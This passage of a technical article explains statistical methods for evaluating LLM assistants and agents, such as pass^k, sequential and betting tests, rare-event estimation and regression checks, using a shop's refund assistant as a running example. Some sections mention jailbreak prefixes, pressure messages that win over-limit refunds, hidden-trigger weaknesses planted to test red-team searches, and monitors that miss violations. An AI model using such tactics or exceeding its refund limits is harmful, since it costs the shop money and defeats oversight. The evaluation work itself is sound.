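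Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the remaining share, B/(B + W). It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents. By the design-effect formula, 20 runs of a GAIA question are equivalent to about three independent trials when the share is 0.30 and little more than one when it is 0.77.

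An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user. The overall quality score barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. But on 16 of the 32 combinations, the agent passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others. It passed every time on 15 and failed every time on one.

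The advice to prefer new requests over repeats applies to estimating one system's pass rate. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out of the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between repeated answers to the same question.

### pass@k and pass^k

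Two measures with nearly identical names describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent trials of a task succeeds. Pass^k, the measure in Song's targets, requires all k to succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If a model passes 90% of independent trials, it has a 99.999999% chance of passing at least one of eight (pass@8) and a 43% chance of passing all eight (pass^8). Pass@8 suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions, run the tests and keep one that works. A shop whose next eight customers have the same problem needs pass^8, because each of them should get a correct answer. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service for this reason.

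Retrying can even harm the shop. If the assistant wrongly approves a refund in 1% of conversations, a customer who opens 20 of them has an 18% chance of at least one wrong approval. The relevant measure is then pass@20, with a wrong approval counted as a success.

To estimate both from n trials of a task with c successes, *τ-bench* uses

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

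and averages over tasks. These are the shares of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, or at least one. With eight successes in ten trials, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, which is too high on average. The formulas need trials that don't affect one another, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds when earlier attempts leave external state unchanged. A harness that forgets to reset the order database breaks both.

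The gap between the two measures is large in practice:

| System and source | k | Average pass rate | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, software repairs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repairs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy planning tasks (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
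| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks (Li and colleagues) | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

The third row comes from *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of operations research, and covers only 32 tasks. The last row comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), in which Li, Ko and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, including refunds and booking changes. Qwen3.8-27B solved nine in ten tasks at least once but only one in ten every time.

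Claude Opus 5 had the highest average in that study, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. If it had succeeded 66.5% of the time on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. It must therefore solve nearly half the tasks almost every time, which is much more useful to a business than the same average spread evenly across tasks. Because success rates vary between tasks, raising an average pass rate to the power k does not give pass^k.

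### A gate that demands all green

Software teams often release a new version only if every automated test passes, which is sensible for ordinary code but can block an acceptable generative system. If a generative system has 200 tests, each of which passes 99% of the time and runs once, the whole suite passes with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. If 99% is good enough for each test, the rule blocks an acceptable system about 87% of the time. For the suite to pass 95% of the time, each test would need a pass rate of about 99.97%.

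A team in this position will probably rerun the suite until it passes. Five attempts raise the chance of a pass from 13% to 51%, but they also give a worse system more chances to pass. If the team instead allows up to five failures anywhere in the suite, the acceptable system passes about 98% of the time, but nearly every version with one completely broken test passes too, because adding one failure to the usual two rarely exceeds the limit.

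A better approach is to give each test its own threshold and enough trials to check it. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to run every test once, then run each failed test ten more times and require nine passes. A test with a 99% pass rate will almost always meet that requirement, and a broken one won't. This can still miss a test whose pass rate has dropped to 50%, because half the time it passes the first run and isn't rerun.

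None of this applies to the shop's hard clauses, where ten clean reruns don't undo one violation.

### Stopping early

Fixed-size tests waste trials when the answer is obvious early. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, the tester decides after each trial whether to accept the model, reject it or run another trial. The tester sets an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, here 95% and 85%, and the error rate to tolerate in each case, here 5%.

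The test keeps a running score of how much better the results fit 95% than 85%:

1. Each success adds ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.111.
2. Each failure adds ln(0.05/0.15), which is −1.099.
3. The tester accepts if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and rejects if it falls to −2.944.

The test accepts an assistant after 27 straight successes, which bring the score to 3.00, and rejects it after three straight failures, which bring the score to −3.30. One failure cancels about ten successes, so an assistant that fails once needs 37 successes to be accepted.

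By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 52 trials on average if the true rate is 95% and about 38 if it is 85%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 90. Bhardwaj, who adapts the test to agents, gives an average of 34 trials for a bad agent in an example with rates of 90% and 80%. His formula gives about 54, so the reduction in trials is closer to half than to the 69% he reports.

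Acceptance rules out 85% but does not establish 95%, since an assistant with a true rate of 91% has roughly even odds of acceptance. The shop could narrow the gap by making 90% the unacceptable rate, but an assistant at 95% would then need about 160 trials on average. Tests can run much longer than the average, so the shop should set a limit in advance and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it. Every trial also needs a new random request, since 27 successes on one request are evidence about that request only.

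### Looking at the results as they come in

Many testers improvise a sequential test by recalculating an ordinary confidence interval as results arrive and stopping when it lies entirely above or below the threshold. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one misses it grows with every look. If the threshold and the true rate are both 95%, a single look at a large sample wrongly excludes the true rate about 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced looks, at least one interval excludes it about 19% of the time, and with 100 looks about 37%. If testing can continue indefinitely, a tester can eventually get either verdict by choosing when to stop.

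Anytime-valid methods remain correct however often the tester looks at the results and whenever the tester stops. One way to construct them is to bet pretend money against the claim that the assistant is bad, for example that its pass rate is at most 85%. The tester starts with 1 euro. Each success multiplies the money by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.118, and each failure divides it by three. If the pass rate is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.118 + 0.15 × 0.333 = 1, so the bet is fair and the tester shouldn't expect to make a profit. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 euros is then at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach 20 euros, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence and stop.

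Twenty-seven straight successes turn 1 euro into 20.15 euros, the same number as in Wald's test. The numbers match because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues show, a well-chosen bet recovers Wald's test exactly. They also point out that the trials need not be independent, as long as the chance of success on each trial, given everything before it, is no more than 85% if the claim is true.

The same method can test clause D directly, by betting against "the pass rate is at most 95%". The boldest bet multiplies the money by 1/0.95 after a success and loses everything after a failure. It reaches 20 euros after 59 straight successes, the same number the zero-failure rule requires. A more cautious bet multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. It needs 97 straight successes, but each failure adds only about 30 to the number of successes needed. In general, a test that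 can be stopped at any time gives wider intervals than a fixed-size test.

### Certifying a family of prompts

An exact interval becomes a certificate when the tester states precisely which population of prompts it covers. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, did this with a tool called LLMCert-B, which tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently. It produces each certificate as follows:

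1. The tester chooses a small set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.
2. The tester defines a distribution of prefixes, meaning text to put in front of the prompts. One distribution consists of random tokens. Another mixes instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.
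3. The tool draws 50 prefixes at random and puts each one in front of every prompt in the set.
4. A detector labels each resulting set of replies biased or unbiased.
5. The tool calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased set.

The choice of distribution made a large difference. With no prefix, GPT-4's replies to 250 prompt sets about professions were unbiased 99.8% of the time, and Mistral 7B's were always unbiased. With the jailbreak mixtures, the average interval was 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 22% to 42% for Mistral 7B.

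The guarantee covers only one prompt set, one prefix distribution, one model and one detector. It bounds the probability that a prefix drawn at random from that distribution will lead to replies that the detector classifies as unbiased, so an attacker who searches for the worst prefix may still succeed easily. The detector for the profession prompts matched human judgements in only 76% of cases, and the interval doesn't account for its errors. Some models also got good certificates because they refused to answer.

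Each certificate has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so up to a dozen of the 250 could be expected to miss. Each certificate also uses only 50 samples. Even if all 50 are unbiased, the interval's lower end is 93%, which is too low to establish a rate like the one in clause D.

The shop could certify its assistant in the same way. The family might be "a request for a 140-euro refund, after a pressure message drawn at random from our list of 500". If the assistant approved no refund in 299 draws, the shop could claim with 95% confidence that it resists at least 99% of the messages on that list, but the guarantee would not cover messages that aren't on it.

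### Many clauses at once

A random sample of requests may contain few or no failed lookups to test clause C, so the tester has to count the applicable trials for each of the four clauses separately.

Testing several clauses creates several chances of error, but the correction needed depends on the decision being made. Under Bhardwaj's rule for whole suites, a suite fails if any test fails and passes only if every test passes. An overall pass needs no correction for the number of tests. If the assistant violates any clause, the suite can pass only if that clause's test wrongly passes, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

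Testing more clauses raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop's assistant satisfies all 20 clauses and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the chance of at least one false failure is 64%. To limit this risk, Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester computes a p-value for each clause, which is the probability of results at least this bad if the assistant satisfies the clause, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. With four clauses, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3 and so on, and the procedure stops at the first value that exceeds its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the first two clauses count as violated. The third value exceeds its limit of 0.025, so the tester cannot declare a violation of the third or fourth clause.

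A shop may also want to publish a minimum pass rate for each clause and be 95% confident that all of them are correct. The simplest way is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the clauses. With four clauses, each needs 98.75% confidence, which raises the number of failure-free trials needed to show a pass rate of at least 95% from 59 to 86. With 20 clauses, each needs 117 trials, only about twice as many as a single clause tested alone.

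Combining the pass rates themselves is riskier, because two models can fail on the same cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another, and when both used the same model, they failed together in 90% of the cases where either failed. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong explanation 5% of the time, and the shop adds a second copy of the same model to check each explanation, which also goes wrong on 5% of cases. With that much overlap, both copies would fail about 4.7% of the time, compared with the 0.25% found by multiplying their failure rates, and the checker would catch almost none of the assistant's errors. The shop should measure the pass rate of the two together.

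## Rare violations and clauses that say "never"

Under clause B, the assistant never approves more than 100 euros for an order. By the zero-failure rule, the shop needs about three million trials without a violation to claim with 95% confidence that violations occur less than once in a million requests. At 25 cents a trial, the test would cost about 750,000 euros. A rate of one in a million would still allow about ten violations a month if the assistant handles ten million requests in that time.

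The shop can run fewer trials by testing only the requests where a violation is possible. Suppose a tenth of requests would take the order's total above 100 euros, and the assistant can't approve more than the customer asks for. An overall violation rate of one in a million is then one in 100,000 among those requests, which takes about 300,000 clean trials to rule out. But no number of clean trials can show that the assistant never violates the clause, because a small enough failure rate could have produced the same result.

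### The 1993 argument about ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a thousand test computers running in parallel would need about 114 years to complete that much testing. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates this low.

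They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If the versions failed independently, the chance of a joint failure would be tiny. But confirming independence at such low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems", from the same year, considers how much confidence a clean record justifies. If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely, the probability that the next m trials are clean after n clean ones is

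(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After three million clean trials, the assistant has only a 23% chance of handling the next ten million requests without a violation. A tester with other evidence can start from a more favourable assumption, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as good development practice could close such a large gap.

Most of this also applies to the refund assistant. The trials must resemble real use, and changing the model or prompt weakens the evidence from earlier trials because they tested a different system. Redundancy is also hard to rely on, since copies of the same model tend to fail together. But the shop can run many conversations at once, so its main obstacle is cost rather than time.

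### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A trial that passes reveals little about how close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the riskiest request in a much larger set:

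1. Draw a sample of requests, for example 1,000, from the population expected in real use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one, either by sampling many replies or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular text.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
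5. Extend the line to a share of one in a million, or whatever scale is of interest, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of the shop's requests each have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of an over-limit approval, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of requests grows tenfold. The line predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The riskiest request in a million would have a probability of 10⁻¹·²⁷, or about 5%. If the 10⁻³ figure had been half as large, the forecast would have been 1.4%, so it is sensitive to the few riskiest requests.

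Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used at most 1,000 requests to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

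Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also assume that future requests resemble past ones. If a customer finds a message that gets a 140-euro refund and posts it on a forum, that assumption quickly fails. If the shop samples each request 1,000 times and never sees a violation, every estimated probability is zero, so the shop can't fit a line to forecast from.

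### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling avoids the wait for rare violations by sampling from an altered system that produces them often, then correcting for the alteration. If p(y) is the probability of reply y in the original system and q(y) its probability in the altered one, the method has four steps:

1. Alter the system so that violations become common.
2. Sample replies from the altered system.
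3. Give each violating reply the weight p(y)/q(y), and every other reply zero.
4. Average the results over all the samples.

Suppose one particular over-limit approval has a probability of one in a million in the original assistant and one in five in the altered one. Its weight is 0.000005. If it appears 20 times in 100 samples from the altered assistant, the estimate is 20 × 0.000005/100, which equals the original probability of one in a million.

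This method can miss a violation that the altered system rarely produces. If the original assistant also makes another kind of over-limit approval nine times in a million, and the altered one almost never does, the estimate will usually stay at one in a million when the true rate is ten in a million. In theory the estimate is still correct on average, because an occasional run will include the missing reply and give it an enormous weight. A tester who does only one run will probably not see it.

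*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this line of work for language models. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small model would choose a particular next token on randomly generated input texts. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured from about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

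Their importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token. They also tried a method that needs no such inputs. It records the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an output, and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

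Importance sampling gave better estimates than recombining activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known answers, which a tester wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned zero. Recombining activations gave overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens, though in a safety test an overestimate is usually less dangerous than an underestimate.

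Later work moved from single tokens to whole replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Under greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A model judge graded the replies, so some of this increase may be grading error. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies.

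Angell and colleagues then shifted the model's activations towards unsafe replies and used the altered model for importance sampling. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results. The reference values came from 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

The study also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can affect the probability of a harmful reply. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% in the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Even an accurate rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will reply to the next customer who asks for the same thing in different words.

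In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the model's weights instead, and checked the results against independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. The method estimated the presence of particular tokens, at rates below one in ten million, on average over 800 times as efficiently as ordinary sampling, even counting training. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to decide whether the assistant meets a limit of one in a million when its true rate is close to that.

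These results come from small models and simple events. Yang and colleagues also warn that nobody can tell from the observed weights whether the altered model has missed some route to the violation. All the methods in this group need access to the model's internals or weights, so a company with only API access to its model can't use them.

### Adaptive statistical verification

Adaptive methods use earlier results to decide what to sample next, but the simplest ones don't get below the sampling limit. Suppose the shop uses Wald's sequential test, which Bhardwaj adapts to agents, to distinguish a violation rate of one in ten million from one in a million. With 5% error rates, the shop still needs about 3.3 million clean trials before it accepts the assistant. The method in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also chooses which input to run next, but its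 simulations use a threshold of 95%, where ordinary sampling is already practical.

Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into several more common ones. If a violation requires six stages, and one run in ten gets through each stage, the overall probability is one in a million. A tester can estimate each stage's probability from about 1,000 runs by restarting from the runs that got through the previous stage. The method requires a score that rises as a run gets closer to a violation. Errors multiply across stages, so if every stage's estimate is 20% too high, the final estimate is about three times the true value.

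Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to replies as the model writes them:

1. Start many replies with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Let the unaltered model extend each reply by a few tokens.
3. Group the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in a violation.
4. Give each group about the same number of replies by copying some and dropping others, then adjust their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.
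5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that violate the rule.

The estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but bad groups make it very noisy. On a story prompt where toxic text appeared about once in 80,000 replies, the best grouping was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability it was estimating. The method also did well on Llama 3.1 8B, but the harmful replies in that test had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which ordinary sampling can measure.

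The samples remain usable if the rule changes. If the shop lowers its limit from 100 to 80 euros, it can recount the violations without running the assistant again.

Some methods give proven bounds for a single prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat all possible replies as a tree in which each branch is a next token with a known probability. The total probability of the violating branches found is a guaranteed lower bound on the violation rate, provided that the grader is right. *BEAVER* (2025) also calculates an upper bound. If a search finds violations with a total probability of 0.001% and shows that branches with a total probability of 99.9% are safe, the true rate lies between 0.001% and 0.1%. For a long explanation, the unexplored probability can be too large for the upper bound to be useful.

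Proving that a model follows a rule on every input is harder still. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, explain that exact verification becomes impractical as networks grow. Their statistical alternative fits a normal curve to a classifier's confidence scores on slightly altered inputs. On networks small enough to verify exactly, its error was at most 1%. That is very good for a general measure of robustness, but it is 10,000 times larger than a violation rate of one in a million.

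### What a search for violations adds

Adversarial search can refute clause B much faster than random sampling, because one confirmed violation is enough, however unusual the message that caused it.

Finding a violation by searching for one doesn't show how often customers will cause it. Wu and Hilton note that a search can be turned into importance sampling if the tester can calculate how likely each message was in the original population. They could do this because they had generated their inputs from known probabilities, but nobody knows the probability that a customer will write a particular complaint. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it tries the wrong inputs.

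A search that finds no violation is evidence of conformity only to the extent that the searcher would have found a violation if one existed. The shop can measure this by planting weaknesses in copies of the assistant, such as a prompt that makes it give in to one kind of pressure, and counting how many the searcher finds without being told about them. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that the real assistant has a weakness. An unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 9% if the searcher finds 90% of such weaknesses, but only to 44% if it finds 20%. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, especially real ones that depend on a hidden trigger, so even the 9% may be too low.

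Forecasting can help direct a search. Jones and colleagues used early results to predict whether an expensive model or a cheap one making many more attempts would find a riskier request on the same budget. Their predictions were correct 63% of the time, and 79% when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

### Replacing the test with a check

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single output token could filter it out. The shop's code can likewise block an over-limit refund by checking the order's total before each payment. Compliance with clause B then depends on whether that check works, however often the model proposes a refund of 140 euros.

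The check always gives the same result for the same input, so the tester needs to try each case only once. If the code counts in whole cents, there are 10,001 possible earlier totals from 0 to 100 euros. Pairing each total with every request from 0.01 to 1,000 euros gives about a billion cases, which a computer can test in minutes. A programmer could also prove the comparison correct in a few lines.

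The remaining risk lies mostly in the code around the comparison:

| Situation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Two requests for 60 euros on the same order arrive at the same moment | The code pays only one |
| The assistant requests −50 euros, then 140 euros | The code rejects the negative amount, so it can't make room for the second |
| The code can't read the earlier total | It blocks the payment and escalates |
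| The payment service times out after paying | A retry doesn't pay again |
| The assistant tries to reach the payment service directly | The service refuses |

A script can replace the model in all these tests and deliberately request the worst amounts at the worst times. Timing faults, a familiar software problem, can still be intermittent, so the shop may need to run the first case many times or use a database that processes changes to the same order one at a time. The evidence for clause B also still holds if the shop changes the model, as long as the new model has no other way to make payments.

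There are still reasons to test the assistant with the check in place. If the model often proposes too much, staff will have to handle many escalations. The model could also correctly approve 90 euros and write, "We'll refund the other 50 euros tomorrow." The payment stays within the limit, but the shop may have to honour the promise. The amount check can't detect this, so the test of clause D has to cover it.

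Code can also enforce most of clauses A and C. It can insert the name of the missing record, so the model doesn't have to write it. An out-of-date record with a wrong timestamp would still pass the check.

No such check exists for clause D or for other rules that depend on meaning, such as "never insult a customer" or "never promise a refund the policy doesn't allow". The shop can only filter replies for these violations with a second model, which can make mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests monitors that output a probability of violation instead of a yes or no, which would let the shop choose how probable a violation must be before staff review the reply.

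If the assistant makes a forbidden promise in one reply in 1,000 and the filter misses 1% of them, a forbidden promise gets through in one reply in 100,000, or about 100 times a month at ten million replies a month. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses at most 1%, it has to catch all 299 forbidden promises in a test. Collecting that many from the assistant takes about 300,000 replies, roughly as many as testing the combined system directly. Measuring the filter separately therefore saves work only if the shop already has real examples, for instance from saved conversations.

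## Detecting that a change has made behaviour worse

When code enforces clause B, the evidence for that clause remains valid after a change of model, unlike the evidence for clause D. If the shop replaces the model, or only rewords the prompt, it has to check for a regression, which is a worsening of behaviour after part of the system changes.

### Changes outside the shop's code

Many regressions begin without anyone editing the program:

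| Change | How it could affect the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| New model snapshot | It divides text into more tokens, so long replies reach the length limit before the closing brace and violate clause A |
| Retired snapshot | Every request fails from the retirement date |
| Provider's serving software | Lower numerical precision or a bug changes the replies, while the snapshot's name stays the same |
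| Prompt edit | A new sentence asking for warmth leads the assistant to promise refunds the policy doesn't allow |
| Tool schema | Someone renames the field "delivered_on" to "date", and the assistant takes it for the order date |

The first row describes a real difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 produces more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 for the same text, according to Anthropic's release notes.

A team can avoid unannounced model changes by pinning a snapshot, which means requesting a dated version instead of a general product name. Pinning only postpones the change, though. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the September 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5, which will stay available until at least 28 September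 2027. These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic runs, while Amazon Bedrock and one of the Google Cloud services set their own.

A shop that pinned Sonnet 4.5 therefore had two months to test a replacement. It had to run any side-by-side comparison in that time, because nobody can run the old version after it retires. The shop may also have to change more than the model name in its requests. Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if a request forces the model to call a tool, so a shop that used this option to guarantee an order lookup would have to do the lookup in its own code.

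Pinning a model doesn't prevent changes to the software around it. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and its new client libraries use that version by default, so a routine library update can make requests that set a temperature fail. The provider can also change how it serves an existing snapshot. Anthropic's notes for 3 November 2026 list three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, whose text carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps software recognise AI-generated text.

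### Comparing two pass rates

The simplest comparison runs the old and new versions on separate random samples of n requests each. If their observed pass rates are p̂₁ and p̂₂, the standard error of the difference is

√((p̂₁(1 − p̂₁) + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)) / n)

With a one-sided 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester declares a regression if the pass rate has fallen by more than 1.645 standard errors. The number of trials per version needed to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ is

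n = (z_α + z_β)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α is 1.645, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 6.18 × 0.25/0.01, or about 155 trials per version. Larger falls need fewer trials. In an example from Bhardwaj, a provider silently updates a model and the share of support tickets that an agent routes correctly drops from 93% to 71%. Detecting that drop takes about 35 trials per version. Detecting a fall from 97% to 94%, which would break clause D, takes about 590.

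According to Bhardwaj, a tester needs about 100 trials for a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in the pass rate. For a fall from 90% to 80%, that is about right if the tester already knows the old rate exactly. If the tester has to measure both rates, each version needs about 215 trials. A long history of results can supply the old rate, but only if the requests, the graders and the provider's servers haven't changed since. It is safer to run both versions during the same hours, alternating between them.

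Comparing two versions usually takes fewer trials if both are run on the same requests. Suppose the old version passes 184 of 200 requests and the new one passes 174. If these were separate samples, the fall would just miss significance, with a p-value of 5.1%. Now suppose that 14 requests passed with the old version and failed with the new one, while four did the opposite. The other 182 requests don't distinguish the versions. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 requests with different results would be equally likely to favour either one, and 14 or more would favour the old version only 1.5% of the time. This is an exact form of McNemar's test.

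Pairing reduces the number of requests needed more when the two versions tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, with 12% of all requests passing only on the old version and 2% passing only on the new one. About 80 shared requests are then enough, instead of 155 for each version. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the figures become 18% and 8%, and pairing does not reduce the number of requests needed per version.

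Some switches happen only because replies vary from run to run, so repeating each request is more useful here than when estimating a single pass rate. Staff should also read the 14 conversations that got worse, since they may all involve the same mistake.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the shop runs only 30 trials per version. The old version passes 27 and the new one passes 24, and the difference is not statistically significant. With so few trials, the test would miss a real fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% about 70% of the time, so a team that wanted to find no significant difference could get that result by running fewer trials.

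A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The shop first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept, such as 3 percentage points. The new version passes only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger loss. The two questions can have different answers:

| Interval for the new pass rate minus the old | Evidence that the new version is worse? | Evidence that any loss is under 3 points? |
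|---|---|---|
| −9 to +2 points | No | No |
| −1 to +2 points | No | Yes |
| −2.5 to −0.5 points | Yes | Yes |
| −9 to −4 points | Yes | No |

In the first row, the shop needs more trials. In the third row, the new version is slightly worse, but by an amount the shop had agreed to accept, perhaps because the model is cheaper.

If both versions really pass 96% of the time, a non-inferiority test needs about 530 trials per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than 3 percentage points worse. With a 2-point margin, it needs about 1,190. Choosing the margin is a business decision, which the shop should make before seeing the results.

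Small losses can add up: five releases that each lose 2 points would all be within a 3-point margin, but together they would take the assistant from 97% to 87%. The shop therefore has to test each release against clause D's fixed threshold as well as against the previous version. The two tests can disagree. A release that falls from 99% to 96% has regressed but still conforms, while one that rises from 92% to 94% is still below the threshold.

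### Comparing whole distributions of output

A pass rate reduces each reply to a yes or no, so it can miss a change the tester didn't think to grade. Three methods compare more of the output.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether an API serves the same model as a reference copy. The tester samples replies to the same prompts from both and scores each pair of replies by the number of positions where their characters or tokens match. The test statistic is

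average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. To find out how large it gets by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two samples and recalculate it.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models, using prompts that asked for continuations of 25 short Wikipedia passages. The altered copies either had a watermark or stored their weights at lower precision. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It could also detect training on an unrelated set of programming examples, often after a single pass through the data.

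In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints, which are services that each offered one of four Llama models, and 11 failed. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. According to the paper, Together AI did not know about the work before publication.

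Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare scores instead of text. A scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network looks for differences between the old and new scores and bets on the next batch. As in the sequential betting tests used for a single version, the tester can stop as soon as 1 euro has grown to 20. A tolerance setting shrinks every payout, so the bets make money only if the scores have shifted by more than the tester allows. The tolerance is much like a non-inferiority margin, except that the tester has to prove the shift exceeds it.

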